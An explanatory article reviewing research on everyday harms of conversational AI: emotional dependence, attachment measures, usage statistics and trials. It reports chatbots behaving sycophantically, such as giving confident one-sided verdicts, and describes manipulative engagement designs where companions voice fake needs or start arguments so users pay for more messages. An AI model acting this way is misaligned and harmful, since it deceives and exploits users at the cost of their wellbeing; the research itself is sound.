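# Everyday harms of conversational AI: dependence, poor guidance and effects on users' wellbeing

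## What harm can a chatbot do when nobody is in crisis?

A chatbot, or conversational AI, is a program built on a language model that talks with people in open-ended text or speech. People use chatbots to write, study, plan and look things up, and many also bring them worries about health, money, work and family. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Much of the public debate about risks to users has concerned emergencies such as suicide, self-harm and psychosis. Everyday harm arises in ordinary use with no emergency, often slowly and without any single alarming message. A user may come to depend on a chatbot emotionally, act on slightly wrong advice, or find after a year that their friendships, judgement or wellbeing (how well their life is going for them) have worsened. Many users also report that chatbots help them, and the same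 person can gain in one respect and lose in another.

In an invented example, Ruth, who is 41 and runs the payroll for a haulage firm, starts using a chatbot in January to tidy up her emails. In February she pastes in a message from her sister about who should drive their mother to hospital appointments, and asks whether it sounds unfair. The chatbot, which has only Ruth's side, replies that her frustration makes sense and that her sister seems to be avoiding responsibility. Ruth answers her sister more curtly than she otherwise would have, and her sister writes less often after that. By May Ruth talks over her day with the chatbot most evenings, at the time she used to ring a friend. In August she drafts an application for a better job, mentions her doubts, and gets a warm reply saying there is no shame in waiting, so she waits. By December she sleeps a little better than a year earlier,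 sees fewer people, and checks most decisions with the chatbot before making them. A safety team reading the whole year of transcripts would find no message to flag.

It is unclear whether the chatbot harmed her. The sister may really have been avoiding responsibility, the friend may have been drifting away anyway, and the application might have failed. Her better sleep was also a benefit. To show harm, one would have to know how her year would have gone without the chatbot, which nobody can observe for a single person.

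The Hemingway Report, a newsletter, divides chatbot harms into three kinds. Crisis harm is an acute psychological emergency, clinical harm is bad advice that affects decisions about care, and psychological harm is a slow, diffuse change in how people think, feel and relate to others. The newsletter's author and a collaborator, Kevin Hou, spent about a month talking to AI researchers, founders and clinicians. They then made a matrix of the three harms and three kinds of company (large technology firms, small ones, and firms that sell mental health products), intended to show where the risk is greatest. They call it a practical tool and say they did not derive it from data, so it does not show how often each harm occurs.

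Bad advice can do damage well outside health care, so for ordinary use the middle category needs to include bad advice about decisions of any kind. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of conversations with the company's own assistant, found people asking about immigration pathways, infant care, medication doses and credit card debt. Some said they asked a chatbot because they could not reach or afford a professional. When such advice is bad, someone can usually check a particular reply and find the error, such as a wrong dose or a deadline that had already passed. Ruth's year contains no such reply, because each answer she got is defensible by itself and any harm comes from their cumulative effect.

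These categories overlap. A wrong dose can put someone in hospital, and a reply that looks right by the standards of crisis prevention can still fail the person. In one of the newsletter's invented examples, a young woman tells ChatGPT that she sometimes thinks about hurting herself. The conversation stops and a helpline number appears. She closes the app without calling, but the company records the exchange as a success.

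### Assistants and companions

Ruth used a general-purpose assistant, a chatbot sold for any task, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A companion app is a chatbot product built for friendship, romance or role-play, such as Replika or Character.AI. Companion apps often have a customisable character with human-like features, and their makers want users to come back to it. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) note that earlier research on attachment to chatbots dealt largely with companion platforms and romantic chatbots. Its findings may not carry over to assistants, because someone who downloads an app to have a friend probably differs from someone who wants help with a spreadsheet even before they start chatting.

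In practice, though, people do not use chatbots only for their intended purpose. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) sorted conversations with a single product by the role that users gave it. It reports that users who treated it as an assistant mostly drafted emails, translated, made images and looked for jobs, while those who treated it as a companion often talked about their mental health. Emotional conversations are often not separate from practical ones. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, consider it more common for users of general-purpose assistants to ask for help with a practical matter and, while explaining it, mention an illness or a question of faith.

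In the Reddit discussions that Huang and colleagues analysed, people said they confided in a chatbot because it is available at any hour, it is anonymous, it does not judge them, and they owe it nothing afterwards. These reasons have little to do with romance, and they apply to assistants as much as to companion apps. People who post about this on Reddit may not resemble other users, and the researchers do not claim that they do.

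*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that conversations about health, relationships and personal reflection tend to run longer than requests for a translation or an image. Designers who tune an assistant to finish tasks quickly may serve troubled users badly, but encouraging long conversations may create other risks when the subject is a marriage or a major life decision.

### Why a chatbot tends to please

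Part of the worry about everyday harm comes from how companies train chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI and two universities, describes two stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to produce replies that count as good.

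Someone has to decide what counts as good, and one widely used method relies on human ratings. People read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to give any reply a score, r. In the usual version, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so that a lead of one point means raters would choose A about 73 times in 100. Developers then adjust the chatbot, over many rounds, towards replies with higher scores.

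Raters score a reply when they read it, so their scores do not reflect later effects, such as whether the user quarrelled with a sister the next day or was lonelier by the autumn. If raters slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, the second model, trained on their scores, learns that preference. Training then pushes the chatbot towards agreement, even if nobody at the company intended it.

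The result is called sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user when this is not warranted. Agreeing with Ruth was warranted if her sister really was shirking, but the chatbot was wrong to give a confident verdict after hearing only one side. Anthropic gives the example of a chatbot telling a user that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" them when it has only the user's account. Its researchers had a language model check conversations for signs of sycophancy, such as giving way when challenged or praising an idea beyond its merit. They found it in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships.

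Ratings are only one possible cause. Anthropic's explanation is that it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic, and that staying neutral is hard when a user pushes back and the other party is absent. Post-training can also counter the tendency, depending on what developers choose to reward. They can train on example answers they have written or chosen, or have a grader mark replies against written principles.

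### How many people, and how many messages

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional or personal matters range from about 2% to nearly half. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in who was sampled and what the researchers counted.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter did so daily. Of all adults, including non-users, 10% said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, 4% for companionship and 20% for medical advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five said they used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

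A survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found a much higher figure. It reported in August that 27% of US adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with assistants such as ChatGPT, and that a third of this group consider the chatbot a friend. But the survey used a broad category, which according to Newsday included entertainment, relationship advice, romantic chats and connection when alone. Pew asked about entertainment separately, and 25% of adults said yes to that question.

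Other surveys cover narrower groups. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI, and almost half of those in severe distress, had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. A Hebrew-language report on the survey (Blizovsky, 2026) gives the exact shares as 29.3% and 47%, from a sample of 584 AI users in Israel. These percentages exclude people who don't use AI. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, describes a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, of whom only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support.

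Company records provide a different measure, a count of messages. Chatterji and colleagues used language models to classify about a million ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%, and games and role-play 0.4%. They contrast this with a ranking by Zao-Sanders, based on posts from Reddit, Quora and similar sites, that put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. People post about uses they find remarkable, so the ranking probably underrepresents routine ones such as rewording an email.

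A share of users and a share of messages can differ widely and both be correct. In July 2025, 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. At 1.9%, about 49 of the 2,600 messages sent by 100 such users would concern relationships or personal reflection. Pew's figures imply that roughly a fifth of American chatbot users seek emotional support at least sometimes. If 20 of the 100 users sent all 49 messages, each would send two or three a week. This calculation combines an American survey with worldwide records and can't establish people's real habits, but it shows that the two figures are compatible. At this scale, even 1.9% amounts to about 340 million messages a week.

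Each message gets only one topic, which lowers the count of sensitive messages. A frightened question about a lump may count as health, and a painful letter to an ex-husband as writing. The analysts also left out users under 18, deleted conversations, and people who had opted out of sharing their data for training. Sensitive talk may well be more common in the excluded data.

Broader definitions give larger shares even in usage data. Anthropic analyzed about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found that users sought personal guidance, meaning advice on what they themselves should do, in about 6% of them. Over half of these conversations concerned health or careers, and 12% concerned relationships. Chatterji and colleagues classified 11% of messages as "expressing", where a user shares views or feelings without seeking information or a completed task. That share may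 be rising. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories, totaling 202,590 conversations, from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In every country, the share of expressive conversations grew over three years from a few percent to about a fifth or more. The volunteers did online piecework and were mostly young, so the level may not hold for their countries as a whole, but the rise also appeared within individual users' histories.

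All of these figures measure reliance at most, meaning regular use of a chatbot for some need, which may be harmless or useful. They do not measure the share of users who show emotional dependence, which is a narrower category.

### Reading the evidence on harm

Almost half of the Israeli users in severe distress had sought support from AI. This is more likely to be because distressed people look for help wherever they can find it than because chatbots made them distressed. Something else, such as a divorce, could also have led to both the distress and the conversations with AI. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations. Following the same people over months helps show which came first, but a hidden common cause could still explain the link.

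A randomised trial deals with the problem by assigning people to conditions at random. One group might use a chatbot daily for a month while the other does without. Random assignment spreads the divorces and bad winters roughly evenly over both groups, so a difference in outcome beyond what luck would produce can be attributed to the chatbot. Trials are less realistic than ordinary use, though, because participants use the chatbot at the researchers' request. A month is also short compared with Ruth's year, so a trial that finds nothing after four weeks does not rule out a change that takes ten months.

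Researchers often report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Suppose scores on a loneliness questionnaire typically spread about 10 points around the average, and at the end of the trial the chatbot group averages 42 and the comparison group 40. Then d = (42 − 40) / 10 = 0.2, which researchers usually call small. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the chatbot group are lonelier than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

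Those 2 points are an average, and very different changes could produce it. Everyone might have become 2 points lonelier, which hardly anyone would notice. Or nine people in ten might not have changed at all while the tenth became 20 points lonelier, which would be serious for that person. The value of d is close to 0.2 in both cases. An average change of zero can also occur when some people get better and others get worse by the same amount. Researchers can look for the affected minority, for example among people who were already lonely, but anyone who checks enough subgroups will find one that stands out by luck. A subgroup result deserves more trust when the researchers named the group in advance. Effects on a small minority matter for a product this widespread, because 1% of a billion users is ten million people.

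Most studies of wellbeing also depend on what people say about themselves. Gottfried and colleagues found that few Americans think chatbots affect their own happiness or relationships; the most common answer was that they neither help nor hurt. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help. Both results are opinions. Slow change is especially hard to report because people can't compare their year with how it would have gone otherwise, so Ruth, asked in December, might well answer "neither".

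Transcripts do not depend on memory, but they do not show what happens after the user closes the window. Anthropic says that it cannot tell from them whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. The second question concerns displacement, meaning time or confidences that go to a chatbot instead of to people. In the English school survey that Dolan describes, nearly all the students who used chatbots for mental health support were also getting help from friends, family or professional services. This suggests that chatbots had not replaced everyone else in these students' lives, though the students may have told their friends less than before.

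## What counts as emotional dependence, and how common is it?

Ruth talks over her day with a chatbot most evenings, so she relies on it, but she may not depend on it. One way to find out is to see what happens when the chatbot is unavailable. If the service goes down one evening and she rings a friend, or watches television and goes to bed, she has lost only a convenience.

Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular chatbot, which the person would miss and could not simply replace with another. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) includes an interview with a user in China who logged in on a new phone and found that the chatbot had forgotten their earlier conversations. The user was heartbroken and compared the experience to losing a close friend. Such grief shows a strong bond, but people also grieve for friends and pets without being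 thought ill. According to Harvard's D3 institute, the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas distinguishes secure attachment from a dysfunctional kind that can lead to anxiety, and does not consider attachment harmful in itself.

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional needs in a way that causes distress when it is unavailable, loss of control over use, or neglect of other parts of life. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reddit user who sometimes cried over the time spent on something imaginary. The user kept going back because the conversations felt good, but ended up lonely again.

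Calling the behaviour an addiction is a stronger claim, because it implies that it follows the pattern of a disorder. The psychologist Mark Griffiths described six components of behavioural addiction. The activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience), changes their mood, takes more and more to satisfy them (tolerance), leaves them feeling bad when they cannot do it (withdrawal), gets in the way of the rest of life (conflict), and resumes after attempts to cut down (relapse). Another Reddit user in the same study reported nearly all of these. The user kept deleting and reinstalling the app, had lost interest in old hobbies, and found that only chatting relieved the stress.

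Hours of use are a poor guide to dependence. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) note in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* that heavy use of a chatbot may remain purposeful and controlled. Someone who spends four hours a day writing a novel with a chatbot may be able to stop tomorrow, while someone who uses one for an hour a day, always at two in the morning before work, may not.

### What the questionnaires measure

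Chen and colleagues built the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) from their interviews with 52 emotionally engaged users, then tested it on 673 Chinese users. People rate 20 statements from 1 to 5, in four groups of five. Emotional realism, the sense that the bond is real, includes "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me". Separation anxiety includes a statement about being heartbroken if the AI failed to recognise them after a system update. Emotional investment includes "I often proactively share my daily life with the AI", and romantic intimacy includes "I enjoy having intimate interactions with the AI".

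The inventory separates types of user well. People who called their chatbot a tool or an assistant scored an average of 2.23, those who called it a confidant 3.59, and those who called it a friend, partner or family member 4.17. Of the users who reported an emotional relationship, 73% had it with a general-purpose assistant rather than a companion app.

A high score does not show dependence, because none of the 20 statements is about failed attempts to stop, lost sleep or neglected work. The first pool of statements included one about being deeply emotionally dependent on the AI, but it did not make the final list. High scorers tended to report that talking to the AI gave their lives more meaning and optimism, with a correlation of 0.53. That is weak evidence of benefit, because people who love a chatbot will probably credit it with a lot, but it makes the score an odd measure of harm. Chen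 and colleagues present the inventory as a neutral measure of how strong a bond is and what it consists of.

Questionnaire designers often include reversed statements, such as one that the AI is only a tool, to catch people who agree with everything. Chen and colleagues removed all of theirs because the answers to them clustered separately, so a habit of agreeing raises a person's score. They also set quotas for each type of relationship, so the share of high scorers in their sample cannot show how common such bonds are.

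Scales meant to measure dependence or addiction have other problems. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers often treated dependence, addiction and overreliance as the same thing. Many had adapted scales for social media or smartphones, and one team had borrowed items from a scale for fast food addiction. One questionnaire combined statements about finding it hard to stop using ChatGPT, feeling that it is like an intimate friend, and always preferring it for finding information. A student who likes using it as a search engine and a person who cannot stop using it may both score high.

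Dagnino and colleagues also object that most of these scales take their criteria from research on behavioural addictions, and so tend to assume that chatbot use is structured like an addiction without testing this. A scale can rank people, but to establish which score marks the start of a problem, researchers would have to compare scores with outside evidence, such as interviews by clinicians or records of missed work.

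### People who call themselves addicted

Shen and colleagues searched 14 Reddit forums for posts and comments about chatbot addiction, up to April 2025, and kept 334 in which people described their own use. Of the 197 that mentioned symptoms, 55% described preoccupation, 32% conflict with other activities, 23% relapse, 19% withdrawal and 14% a change of mood. These are five of Griffiths's six components of addiction, and the researchers don't list the sixth, tolerance.

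The largest group of entries, 125, concerned role-play, in which users became absorbed in invented worlds and characters. The companion type, with 86 entries, involved a strong emotional tie to a chatbot, for example as a partner or friend. Thirteen entries fell into a type that the researchers call the epistemic rabbit hole, in which the search for answers draws users in. Only the companion type closely resembles emotional dependence. A teenager who cannot stop writing new plots for a television character may have lost control of their chatbot use without ever turning to the chatbot for comfort. Difficulty managing emotions was also more common in the companion group, appearing in 36% of entries with symptoms, compared with 17% for role-play.

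The researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so they found people who already saw their use in those terms. They counted entries rather than people, and nobody examined the writers. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) sorted posts from two forums, one on the dangers of AI and one for chatbot addiction. About 15% of the posts had addiction, dependency or displaced relationships as their main theme, and another 13% dealt with relapse and recovery. These shares depend on which forums the researchers choose, and neither study can show how common dependence is among users.

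### Is it an addiction?

*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025, cited by Suh and colleagues) argues that intensive use of ChatGPT should not count as a pathology without clear evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and functional impairment. A 2026 critical narrative review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies and concluded that they had shown neither true attachment to chatbots nor a distinct addiction.

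The disagreement over whether people become attached to chatbots is partly about the word "attachment". Attachment theory began with infants and their caregivers, and Chen and colleagues consider it an incomplete guide here because it assumes a conscious human partner. They use the term "affective bonding" instead. One can accept that people feel real grief when a chatbot loses its memory and still doubt that their tie to it is attachment in the original sense.

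Chatbot addiction has no official diagnosis. Psychiatrists have a precedent in internet gaming disorder, for which the American diagnostic manual lists nine criteria and requires at least five within twelve months. That category remains controversial. An official diagnosis for chatbot addiction could help people get treatment, but it could also lead heavy users with no problem to think that they are ill.

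Shen and colleagues reply that the accounts they gathered from Reddit, in which people described neglecting schoolwork and repeatedly failing to quit, supply some of the evidence critics found missing. They agree that everyday behaviour should not be classed as a disease, but argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed also hurts users. They also think different types of addiction may need different help, so a single vague concept of overuse would do little to help clinicians.

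Their data also offer some support for the critics. In 22 of the role-play entries, users mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, fantasising so excessive that it interferes with daily life. One had struggled with it for a long time before finding Character.AI. A sceptic can describe this as an old problem with a new outlet, but the user said the app had made the daydreaming far more intense. If that is right, the chatbot did harm, whether or not the result should have its own name.

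The posts are good evidence that some people lose control of their chatbot use and suffer for it, but showing that this is a separate disorder would require clinicians to examine such people and rule out conditions they already had. Companies do not need to wait for that evidence before they try to reduce the harm.

### Signs of dependence in real conversations

Questionnaires and forum posts depend on people noticing a problem. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of dependence in the conversations themselves. They define emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. From earlier research, they listed 14 behaviours that may point to it and, separately, 35 harms. After the team removed transcripts that were purely role-play, coders applied both lists to the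 remaining 114, which 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated.

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%). The coders found a harm they could link to the chatbot in only 12 (10.5%).

The higher figure is not an estimate of dependence, because the list includes some mild behaviour. The most common item, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, appeared in 58 transcripts, and the coders applied it to one user for asking the chatbot about its life as a spy. The list also includes feeling less alone, which many people would call a benefit. The item named "emotional dependence" appeared in 16 transcripts, but it means seeking comfort from the chatbot, which is closer to plain reliance. Clearer signs of dependence were rare. In five transcripts, users implied that they had no need to talk to other people, and in one, a user returned to the chatbot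 compulsively. Just five transcripts contained 61% of all the user messages that the coders marked.

Among the 117 instances of harm, 37 were negative emotions, 19 dependency, 14 anger and 9 distress. Displacement of human contact and divorce accounted for one each. Some of the distress came from clumsy replies. When one man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, it asked for his name. He was hurt, but not necessarily because he was dependent on it. Dependence was counted as both a behaviour and a harm, so the two often occurred together partly because of how they were defined. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the behaviours caused the harms. They also could not observe much gradual change, because half of the users whose records had usable dates had donated histories covering no more than a few hours.

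They also tested whether language models could find the 14 behaviours automatically. They scored each detector with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour) and recall R (the share of real cases that the detector finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met the team's standard, which included an F1 score of at least 0.70 (a perfect detector scores 1). No set-up met it for compulsive return or having no need to talk to others, the two behaviours closest to loss of control and neglect of other people. The models found none of the six known cases of these behaviours.

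The passing scores overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because each test set had one real case for every four other messages, while real cases were far rarer in the full transcripts. For example, coders found 87 messages among 12,726 in which users deferred to the chatbot on an emotional judgement, such as whether they were overreacting to a partner. The best detector for these messages scored 0.93. If its precision and recall were both 0.93, it would find 81 of the 87 and wrongly flag about 6 of the 348 other messages in the test set, or 1.75%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 220 of the 12,639 other messages in the full set, so only about one flag in four would be right. The true result might be better, because the researchers deliberately made half of the other messages in the test hard to tell apart from real cases. They warn against reading their scores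 as precision in real use.

### From a percentage to a number of people

In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. The company first defined how healthy engagement differs from worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It then estimated how often conversations matched that definition.

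ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025. If 0.15% of them showed signs of strong attachment, that was roughly 1.05 million people, and the same share of a billion users would be 1.5 million. Users sent 18 billion messages a week that month. If 0.03% of those showed such signs, that was 5.4 million messages, or about five for each flagged person, while the average user sent 26 messages of any kind. If these figures are roughly right, even people who show signs of strong attachment probably spend much of their time with ChatGPT on other things.

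The estimate could be too low or too high. A person who stays up until four every night asking about recipes and films may be dependent without ever writing a message that fits the definition. But because the signs are so rare, even a low error rate could inflate the count. If the method wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, false alarms would make up two thirds of the 0.15%. OpenAI cautioned that small changes in measurement could change the numbers a lot. Outsiders cannot repeat the count because the conversations are private, as are the transcripts that Anthropic has rated for dependency.

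The weekly figure of 0.15% also doesn't show how long people are affected. The million people might be largely the same ones every week, which would suggest a small group with a lasting problem, or they might be a changing group who each had a bad week.

Suh and colleagues got a much higher figure from a questionnaire. Of 114 American adults, 7 (6.1%) scored above the midpoint of a scale of problematic AI use, meaning use that is hard to regulate and interferes with other parts of life. With so few people, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. No one's average answer reached "somewhat agree". The researchers left out two of the original scale's items, on irritability without access and failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey had similar items. The 6.1% therefore doesn't account for two of the main signs of dependence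 and, like OpenAI's figure, is not a count of dependent people.

### Which motives come before a problem?

That survey was mainly meant to find out who would develop problems. In August 2024, participants stated their motives for using AI, and a year later the researchers measured problematic use. The motives were of four kinds: to escape stress or problems, to have company, to be entertained, and to get things done or learn.

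All four motives predicted more problematic use. People whose social motive was one standard deviation stronger (a typical distance from the average) scored about a third of a point higher on the five-point scale. For practical motives, the difference was about a fifth of a point. When the researchers put all four into one model, none stood out from the others. This may be because people who use AI eagerly for one purpose often do so for others, and 114 people are too few to separate the motives' effects. Loneliness and mental health at the outset did not predict later problematic use, although the sample could easily have missed a small effect. Older participants later reported more problematic use.

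Emotional use at the end of the year, meaning using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, accounted for about 60% of the link between overall motivation for using AI and problematic use, compared with 18% for frequency of use. Even people who had started using AI for practical reasons tended to report more problems if they also used it emotionally.

That result needs some caution because the original scale of problematic use includes turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety. People who use AI to manage their feelings will score higher on such an item almost by definition, and the researchers measured this use and problematic use in the same survey. They also had no measure of problematic use from 2024, so some participants may have had the problem before they stated their motives. Participants who dropped out were younger, more impulsive and more likely to report a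 mental health condition, so those who remained were at lower risk than the original group.

The participants came from a 2024 experiment in which researchers assigned 89 people to use a chatbot for social and emotional conversations for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others carried on as usual. The first group grew more attached to their chatbots, but neither group reported more dependence. A year later, Suh and colleagues found no reliable difference in problematic use between those who returned from the two groups. Ten minutes a day at a researcher's request is light use, and people who seek out a chatbot on their own at a bad time may respond differently.

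## How does ordinary use turn into dependence?

Ruth started using a chatbot to tidy up her emails. A month later, she pasted in a message from her sister to get a second opinion. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that emotional support from chatbots typically begins this way, during practical work with a general-purpose assistant. They compare it to a friendship at work, where two people share a task for a while before one mentions something personal and gets a kind answer.

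The proposed process starts with a request such as help with a tense email or a list of questions for a doctor. While explaining it, the user mentions being angry with a colleague or frightened of a diagnosis. The chatbot responds to the feeling as well as the task, perhaps by calling the anger understandable. Many users did not expect that, so they think better of the chatbot as a confidant. The next time something upsets them, they are a little more likely to open the chatbot instead of ringing someone.

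Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that early choices make it easier to continue on the same path and harder to switch. If Ruth tells the chatbot about her day on Monday, she can carry on from there on Tuesday. Her friend hears less, and by May a phone call would begin with weeks of catching up. A new human confidant could draw her away from old friends in the same way, but they would sometimes be asleep, busy or in a bad mood. Shi and colleagues think the chatbot's pull is stronger because it is always available.

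Some people's histories fit this account. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. One woman, who used Claude and Gemini, said hers began when the chatbot wrote an essay on a topic they had been discussing and added a line thanking "my human partner". She asked what it meant, the chatbot asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. But interviews with people who ended up in a relationship can't show how often practical use leads to one. To measure that, researchers would have to follow a large group of people who started by using chatbots for emails and essays, including those who never went further.

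### Do people come to prefer the chatbot?

The main evidence for path dependence comes from a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal matters with a person or with an AI. Among those given personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those given non-personal topics.

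Each of these figures is a before-and-after change within one group, which could come from anything that happened that month, such as favourable news about AI. Comparing the groups is more informative, because people with non-personal topics also chatted every day during the same month. The comparison suggests that the personal content made the difference, although Shi and colleagues report no statistical test of the gap between groups.

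The size of the change is unclear because Shi and colleagues do not give the question's exact wording or the possible answers, and their percentages could mean two things. If 70 people in 100 preferred a human at the start, a fall of 10.3 percentage points would leave about 60, while a fall of 10.3% from the starting level would leave about 63. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the trial's original report, does not list the question among its main outcomes or exploratory measures. The result may therefore have been picked out afterwards, which would make it more likely to be a fluke. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study, and those who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been among the first to leave.

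The trial also tested only part of the proposed process. Participants with personal topics confided in the chatbot because the researchers told them to, so their results can't show that practical tasks lead people to confide. The non-personal group came closer to everyday practical use. Its prompts, which included rehearsing how to decline an invitation and deciding whether to confront a noisy neighbour, left users plenty of room to mention a feeling, yet the group's preferences barely moved. Shi and colleagues conclude that ordinary exposure is enough to redirect people, and they want regulation to cover general-purpose assistants partly for this reason. Results from the group that chose its own topics give some support to that conclusion. But overall, the trial provides stronger evidence that confiding in a chatbot changes people's preferences than that ordinary tasks lead them to confide.

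A stated preference also doesn't show what people did, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. In the trial, Fang and colleagues asked participants how many friends and relatives they had recently seen or heard from, could talk to about private matters, and could call on for help. By the end, people assigned personal topics did not differ reliably on these questions from people who chose their own, even though the personal-topic group's stated preference for humans had fallen further. But the questions are coarse. Someone who sees the same four friends but has stopped telling them anything important might give much the same answers as before.

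People assigned personal topics also finished with slightly lower emotional dependence than those who chose their own, by about 0.06 points on a five-point scale. This counts against any simple account in which confiding in a chatbot leads people to prefer it, and preferring it leads them to depend on it. A person may reasonably decide that a chatbot is a good place to take a worry at three in the morning and still manage well without it.

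### Five weeks with an assigned assistant

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on how people's opinions of a chatbot change. It reports the five-week experiment from which Suh and colleagues later recruited their participants. The 89 people asked to have daily personal conversations each used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi.

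Ratings of attachment rose by 61% in this group and by 28% among the people who used AI as usual. The difference of 33 percentage points is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 64. Attachment also started low, and the average rating was still below neutral after the increase, at 2.58 out of 5, but 36 of the 89 people agreed at the end that they felt attached to their chatbot.

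Surprise seems to have played a part, as Shi and colleagues' account would predict. Ratings of the chatbot's empathy rose by 35% in the assigned group, compared with 9% in the other. Of the 59 people who raised their empathy rating and said the chatbot's emotional intelligence met or exceeded their expectations, 22 said they had expected little or none. People who already used AI more than once a week became less attached than newcomers, perhaps because they had less to discover. But these frequent users reported a larger rise in withdrawal symptoms.

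Before the study, one participant had used ChatGPT only for a podcast and for light information. By the fourth week, after a bad fight with a partner, the participant was crying while typing to it and opening up more than ever before. The participant later said ChatGPT knew things even close friends did not, and cried when the study ended.

At the end, 32.6% of the assigned group agreed that AI was a primary source of mental health and emotional support for them, compared with 8.3% of the other group. The assigned group seems to have changed where they turned for support, though some of the difference may only reflect that the researchers had asked them to use AI for this. The study found no sign that people were withdrawing from others. Participants did not come to like other people's company less, and few in either group said that AI had reduced their time with friends and family. Some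 said that its advice had helped them get along with people. Both groups became slightly less comfortable with seeking companionship from AI.

### Product features that may strengthen the bond

Path dependence could occur even if a chatbot's designers never thought about keeping users. But companies that make money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases have a reason to encourage people to stay. Chen and Hiniker looked for features that might do this. They interviewed 16 people, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats.

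Chatbots appeal to people partly because they are always available, and some replies draw attention to this. When a Replika user worried that she would end up alone, the chatbot assured her that she would meet people and added "you have me". She said it stopped seeming like a tool at that moment. Memory had a similar effect on another woman, whose companion sometimes brought up a small detail she had mentioned days earlier. She took this as a sign that it cared about her.

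Some chatbots also wrote as if they had needs of their own. A man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that his tiredness had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, so he began asking about its worries instead of discussing his own. A woman who used the Chinese app Maoxiang said that her companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved it and did not believe her when she swore that she did. Such messages make users feel responsible for the chatbot, so leaving can feel like neglecting someone.

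Questions at the end of nearly every reply also kept conversations going. One woman's companion app started arguments and then blocked her until she won it back. She used up her free daily messages much faster during these arguments and had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker call such designs relationship-based deceptive patterns, which they define as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users serve the product's interests at the expense of their own.

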